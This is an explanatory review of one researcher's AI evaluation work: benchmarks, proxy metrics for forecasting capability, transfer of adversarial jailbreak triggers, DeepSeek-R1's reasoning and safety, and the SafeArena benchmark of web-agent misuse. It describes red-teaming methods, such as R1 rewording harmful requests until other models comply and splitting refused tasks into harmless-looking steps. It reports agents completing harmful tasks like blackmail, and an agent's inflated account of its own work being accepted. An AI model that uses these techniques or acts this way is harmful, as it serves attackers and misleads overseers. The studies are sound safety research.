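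GPT-4o both wrote the document questions and graded the answers, which is also a possible conflict of interest. But its grades agreed with the majority of three human graders on 91 of 100 answers, and it did not get the top score. The strictness of the grading probably matters more. An answer failed if it included anything irrelevant, even if it covered every required point. When the researchers counted only the required points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 36.1% to 49.0%, while GPT-4o's rose from 55.3% to 58.3%.

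CHASE seems accurate enough to distinguish a model that scores 40% from one that scores 60%. But about 7% of its math problems are faulty, so it could not reliably distinguish two models that both score above 90%, as happened with SVAMP.

### Proxy metrics

Even a good benchmark can be a poor guide during a model's development. Running it may require human graders or special software, and small or half-trained models may all score no better than chance. Developers often look instead at cross-entropy loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, because it takes little compute and changes smoothly during training. But two models with almost the same loss can differ a lot on real tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) gives one reason this happens on multiple-choice tests. A model's accuracy depends on how the probability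 of the right option compares with those of a few specific wrong ones, so predicting the right option's probability is not enough to predict accuracy.

The 2026 paper that Patel led proposes giving the candidate model an expert's written solution to a problem and comparing the model's prediction at each token with what the expert wrote. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step when given the earlier ones. In a blog post about the work, *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, Patel (2026) argued that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to get than the full test.

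For a solution of n tokens, the score is a weighted average:

score = s × (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here m is a measurement at one token, for example 1 if the model's top prediction matches the expert's token and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets how much that token counts. The sign s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher score is always better.

Suppose a solution has four tokens and the model matches all but the third.

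| Token | Match (m) | Weight (w) | m × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The weighted score is 1.1 / 2.0 = 0.55, compared with 3 / 4 = 0.75 without weights. It is lower because the model missed the token with the largest weight.

Weights help because nearly every model predicts commas and words like "the" well, so those tokens do little to distinguish models. A rare token, such as a key number in a proof, is more informative. Patel and colleagues defined ten measurements, including the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions and how spread out those predictions are. They combined these with eight weightings, such as by a token's rarity or the model's uncertainty, to get 80 proxy metrics. A model's score on a task is the average over all the problems. Because the model doesn't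 generate an answer, each evaluation takes less than five minutes, while running a benchmark of 100 problems once takes about two hours.

### Three tests of the proxy metrics

The first experiment ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights, on six hard benchmarks in math, science, programming and general knowledge. Three stronger open models supplied the expert solutions. The researchers measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one, about 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the predicted order is reversed.

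Even the best single proxy metric, chosen in hindsight, had a mean correlation of only 0.62, so the team trained a simple ranker to combine all 80 metrics. They trained it using known scores on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 ways of choosing two benchmarks from six. The ranker's mean correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. A combination of just three metrics reached 0.78.

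This method needs known scores on other tasks, so it can't rank models from expert solutions alone. It also needs scores on several tasks. With only one known benchmark, the three-metric version fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had known scores. The comparison with loss is also a little uneven, since the loss baseline used no benchmark scores. Ranking models by their average on the known benchmarks would be a useful extra baseline, and it might do quite well because a model that is strong on one reasoning test is often strong on others.

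The second experiment tested whether small models could help choose training data. Other researchers had already trained models with a billion weights, and much smaller ones, on each of 25 corpora, or collections of text. The task was to predict from the small models which corpora produced the best large models on ten fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks. The best proxy metric put more than 85% of the pairs of corpora in the right order, using small models trained with about 1/100,000 of the large model's compute. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The metric was whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. The researchers picked it after comparing all 80 metrics on these same corpora, so a team that had to choose a metric in advance might do worse.

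The third experiment forecast the progress of a single model, AI2's OLMo-3-7B, during training. The researchers first showed that suitable proxy metrics follow a curve of the form a − b·t^(−c), where t is the training step, which rises quickly and then levels off toward a. They then used proxy metrics to predict benchmark accuracy, fitting their curves to the first 80,000 steps and forecasting accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the proxy forecast was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others it was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact.

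*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports more promising results for forecasting from compute. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, a simple formula with two parameters predicted accuracy directly from the training budget. The two results are compatible because the formula assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, while in a single training run like OLMo's the ratio keeps growing. The formula also would not help to rank 18 models that different companies had trained in different ways.

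The researchers acknowledge that much remains untested. The study used only eighteen models, and all the forecasting results come from one model design at one size. The best metric varied by setting, and the team did not systematically check how sensitive the results are to choices such as how many early checkpoints to use. They selected training data only for the easier multiple-choice tests, not for hard reasoning, and did not try the method on open-ended writing, very long documents or tasks where a model acts as an agent. They used only strong models as experts. They kept solutions that reached wrong answers, so the method tolerates some mistakes, but they don't know how quickly it would degrade with weaker experts.

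## Studies of reasoning models, adversarial triggers and web-agent misuse

Three of Patel's four group projects with Reddy test, at least in part, what models do when a user requests something harmful.

### Whether adversarial triggers work on many models

In 2023, other researchers reported that adversarial triggers found on one model also made other models answer harmful requests. If that were generally true, an attacker could find a trigger using a free model and use it against a commercial one. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open models.

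They measured how much a trigger increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, as graded by a separate model, Llama-Guard. Triggers from the models used in the 2023 study worked on some of the other models but failed on many, and for three models the average increase was zero. Triggers did not even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model. The team reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that the method they tested does not reliably find a trigger that works on every model, not that no such trigger exists.

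The most resistant models were trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between answers to teach a model to favor the better ones. Six of the 13 models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had this training. Even triggers found on these models often failed against them. On the larger Llama 2 model, they raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points.

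Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals, is a cheaper way to make it safe than preference optimization. Meade and colleagues compared five models trained this way with two trained with preference optimization. Without adversarial triggers, some of the fine-tuned models looked just as safe as the preference-optimized ones.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a trigger |
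|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimization | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Fine-tuning | 20.4% |

With triggers, all five fine-tuned models did worse than the other two. The most informative case is DistilLlama2-7B, which the team made by training the base Llama 2 model to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's answers. It learned to refuse almost as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat but was far easier to jailbreak. Triggers found on fine-tuned models also worked on new kinds of request, such as requests for hate speech.

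This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without becoming hard to attack. It is weaker evidence that preference optimization itself makes a model resistant, because the models probably also differed in how much safety training they had. Saferpaca's training data, for example, included only a few hundred safety examples. The team also tested only one attack method and stopped each search after 24 hours. Large differences between models persist, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading models, though it compares whole products and not kinds of training.

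### How DeepSeek-R1 reasons

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shows users its reasoning steps. OpenAI had hidden these steps in its earlier reasoning model, o1. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) used R1's visible steps to study how it works through problems.

Patel is second of 17 authors and is listed as an equal contributor with the first author, Sara Vera Marjanović. He wrote the initial code for all the experiments and worked on the sections about chain length, long inputs, misleading inputs and newer models. Meade and Mehar Bhatia ran the safety tests.

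The researchers found that R1's reasoning chains usually have four stages. They illustrated these with a school math problem about how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white.

1. **Problem definition.** R1 restates the problem and what it needs to find.
2. **Bloom cycle.** R1 splits the problem into parts and reaches a first answer. Half of 2 is 1, so the total is 3.
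3. **Reconstruction cycles.** R1 reconsiders its answer, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Here it repeatedly checks whether "half that much" could refer to something other than the blue fiber.
4. **Final decision.** R1 expresses confidence and gives the answer, 3.

To check this description, the team used GPT-4o to label 400 chains from four kinds of task and reviewed the labels by hand. The first and last stages each took about the same number of tokens across the four kinds of task. Chains differed in length mainly because of the reconstruction cycles.

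In some reconstructions R1 tries a new approach, but in many it returns to an idea it has already checked. The researchers call this rumination. One problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 got the correct answer, 720, on its first attempt. It then tried another approach, which gave 240, and went back and forth between the two. By the twentieth reconstruction it had found a third answer, 480. R1 also repeated its own phrases more often on harder math problems.

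### Whether longer reasoning helps

To test whether the extra reasoning is useful, the researchers had R1 attempt each of 30 hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school math contest, 50 times. They sorted the attempts at each problem into five groups by length. Averaged over the problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The same pattern appeared when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve, however long its reasoning was.

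Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out the explanation that harder problems have longer chains and more wrong answers. But R1 determined the length of each chain, so a long chain could be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The researchers suggest that in long chains, R1 may either start on a wrong approach and continue without success until it stops, or find the right answer and then wrongly reject it. The extra reasoning does harm only in the second case. The researchers stress that their results are not an argument against longer reasoning on problems that short chains can't solve.

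In a separate test, they cut R1's reasoning off early and made it answer. On GSM8K, a school math benchmark, R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens without a limit. They could remove nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy, which means that much of the reasoning on easy problems was unnecessary.

The peak in accuracy also appeared in two newer reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Qwen3's reasoning chains look much like R1's, but those of gpt-oss are much shorter and have no repeated checking, so rumination can't fully explain the peak.

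### Long and misleading prompts

The R1 study's sections on prompts continue Patel's earlier work. The team tested R1 on the long document and code problems from CHASE, Patel's benchmark from the same year. On documents, R1 scored 45.2%, better than the 33.8% of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, but well below the 63.2% of Gemini 1.5 Pro. R1 and V3 both scored 36.6% on code, so reasoning helped only with the documents.

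Another experiment tested whether R1 would follow examples that it could tell were wrong. The prompt showed 32 short texts labeled positive or negative, with no instructions, and R1 had to label one more. It scored 98% when all the labels were correct and 6% when all were reversed, so it nearly always followed the reversed labels. It reasoned longest when 75% of the labels were wrong, averaging 2,412 tokens compared with 407 when all were correct. In one such case, R1 guessed that the label depended on whether the text contained an even number of e's.

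R1 also tended to follow false statements in a prompt. When a passage put the Arctic Circle at Oslo, R1's reasoning included the fact that the circle is much farther north, but its answer was still "Oslo", based on the passage. R1 and V3 each followed false passages in 78% of cases.

### Safety of DeepSeek-R1

The team gave R1 and V3 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and again used Llama-Guard to grade the answers. R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of the requests, and V3 to 18.0%.

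| Type of request | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Misinformation | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Illegal activity | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| General harm | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| All requests | 30.0% | 18.0% |

These percentages work out to 60 harmful answers for R1 and 36 for V3. Half of the difference comes from the chemical and biological requests, where R1 gave 13 harmful answers and V3 gave one.

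It is unclear whether reasoning made R1 less safe. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but trained them differently, so they differ in more than reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues found the result unsurprising because R1 had not had extensive safety training. Later reasoning models can be much safer. On HarmBench, where 1 is the safest score, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists 0.47 for R1 and 0.98 for GPT-5.

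R1 could also reword harmful requests so that other models answered them. Its rewordings raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 73.0% for Google's Gemma 2 and from 13.5% to 76.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Earlier models from both families resisted triggers in the 2024 study, so resistance to triggers may poorly predict resistance to attacks in ordinary language.

### SafeArena

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window will still carry them out when it controls a browser. Patel, the fifth of nine authors, helped design the study, create the tasks and write the paper, while four of the others ran the experiments.

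SafeArena has 250 harmful tasks, 50 in each of five categories: misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. Agents carry them out on working copies of four kinds of website: a discussion forum, an online store, a code-sharing platform and a system for managing a store. Each harmful task is paired with a safe one that requires similar steps. In one pair, the agent must send the shop owner either a blackmail threat or a thank-you note for a discount. The researchers wrote 150 pairs by hand and checked the other 100, which GPT-4o-mini had drafted.

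The safe twins matter because an agent that fails to do harm may just not be good at using websites. The table shows completion rates from McGill NLP's *SafeArena Leaderboard*, measured by scripts that check, for example, whether the right message appeared on the right page.

| Agent | Safe tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 7.6% | 57.7% |
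| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 14.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8.4% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2-VL 72B | 24.4% | 26.0% | 0.8% |

Claude and Llama both completed few harmful tasks. Claude refused most of them, while Llama refused few but also did poorly on safe tasks. When the researchers started the agents partway through each harmful task, Llama's completion rate doubled to 22.8% while its refusal rate hardly changed, which suggests that it had often failed because it lacked the ability to finish, not because it refused.

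Tur and colleagues assign each attempt at a harmful task to one of four risk levels so that they can separate refusal from failure. People rated two of the agents on this scale, using the hand-written tasks.

| Risk level | What the agent does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses immediately | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | Starts, then refuses | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | Tries and fails | 29.9% | 77.1% |
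| 4 | Completes the task | 6.2% | 22.2% |

A completion rate would count only level 4, but the risk levels also show that Qwen-2 attempted almost all of the tasks it failed to complete. A more capable agent might have completed them. Even Claude's refusals could be bypassed. When a person split 49 of the tasks it had refused into harmless-looking steps, Claude completed all of them.

The researchers also report a normalized safety score, which is the percentage of an agent's completed safe tasks whose harmful twins it did not complete. If an agent completes 50 safe tasks and 20 of their harmful twins, it scores 60%. Claude scored 55.0% and Qwen-2 21.5%. The score only partly removes the effect of ability, because an agent can complete one twin and fail the other by accident. For instance, some agents failed a safe task because the product was farther down the page. This may be why Llama scored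 34.0%, above GPT-4o's 31.7%, despite refusing less than half as often.

In the paper's best-known results, GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful requests and Qwen-2 completed 27.3%. These figures are higher than the scripts' figures because GPT-4o, acting as a judge, assigned the risk levels. They probably cover only the 150 hand-written tasks, although the paper gives the total as 250, because 34.7% matches 52 out of 150 but no whole number out of 250.

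### Newer agents

McGill NLP's SafeArena leaderboard lists only the five original agents, all now old. Newer agents have been tested on other tasks, so their results are not comparable with SafeArena's, but they suggest that web-agent misuse is still a problem.

*SafeArena* found that safety training for chat carried over poorly to web tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for computer-use agents on tasks where the user's instruction looks harmless. Agents made by adding control software to a general model went ahead with about 95% or more of the tasks, however much safety training the model had. Claude models that directly controlled the computer refused much more often.

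Refusals can also depend heavily on the setting. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in one set of security tests and none in another. The paper attributes this partly to the models' tendency to judge whether a target is real from its web address. A single refusal rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave elsewhere.

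Other researchers have adopted the idea of separating ability from safety. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) applies SafeArena's risk levels to groups of agents that work together. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, counts tasks completed with a specified harm separately from those completed without it. It finds that agents with high success rates can also cause substantial harm.

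### Judging whether an agent succeeded

The gap between SafeArena's two figures for GPT-4o raises the more general problem of how to tell whether a web agent has done its task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), on which Patel is fourth of ten authors, compared the usual evaluation methods with expert judgment.

The researchers collected 1,302 trajectories, which record what an agent saw and did and the reasons it gave. The trajectories came from four models working on 351 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Six experts judged whether each attempt succeeded, risked side effects or got stuck in a loop. A second expert also reviewed a sample of the attempts, and the two reviewers agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

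The researchers then tested 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own scoring rules against the experts' judgments. The rules recognized only 55.9% of the successes that the experts found. In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the rule accepts only the park's name.

The LLM judges more often made the opposite mistake, marking failed attempts as successful. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the attempts it marked as successful were failures, compared with 16% for the rules. Judges often accepted an agent's own account of its actions. In one case, the user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. All 12 judges used models from early 2025 or before, and current models may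 well do better.

These errors can change which agent looks best. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

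SafeArena's scripts follow WebArena's templates, so they may also miss some completed tasks, while its GPT-4o judge may count too many. On the hand-written harmful tasks, GPT-4o's completion rate was 20.7% according to the scripts and 34.7% according to the judge, and the true figure could well lie between them. Qwen-2's rate was 24.0% according to the scripts, 27.3% according to the judge and 22.2% according to human raters, so the scripts were closer than the judge to the human figure and did not undercount.
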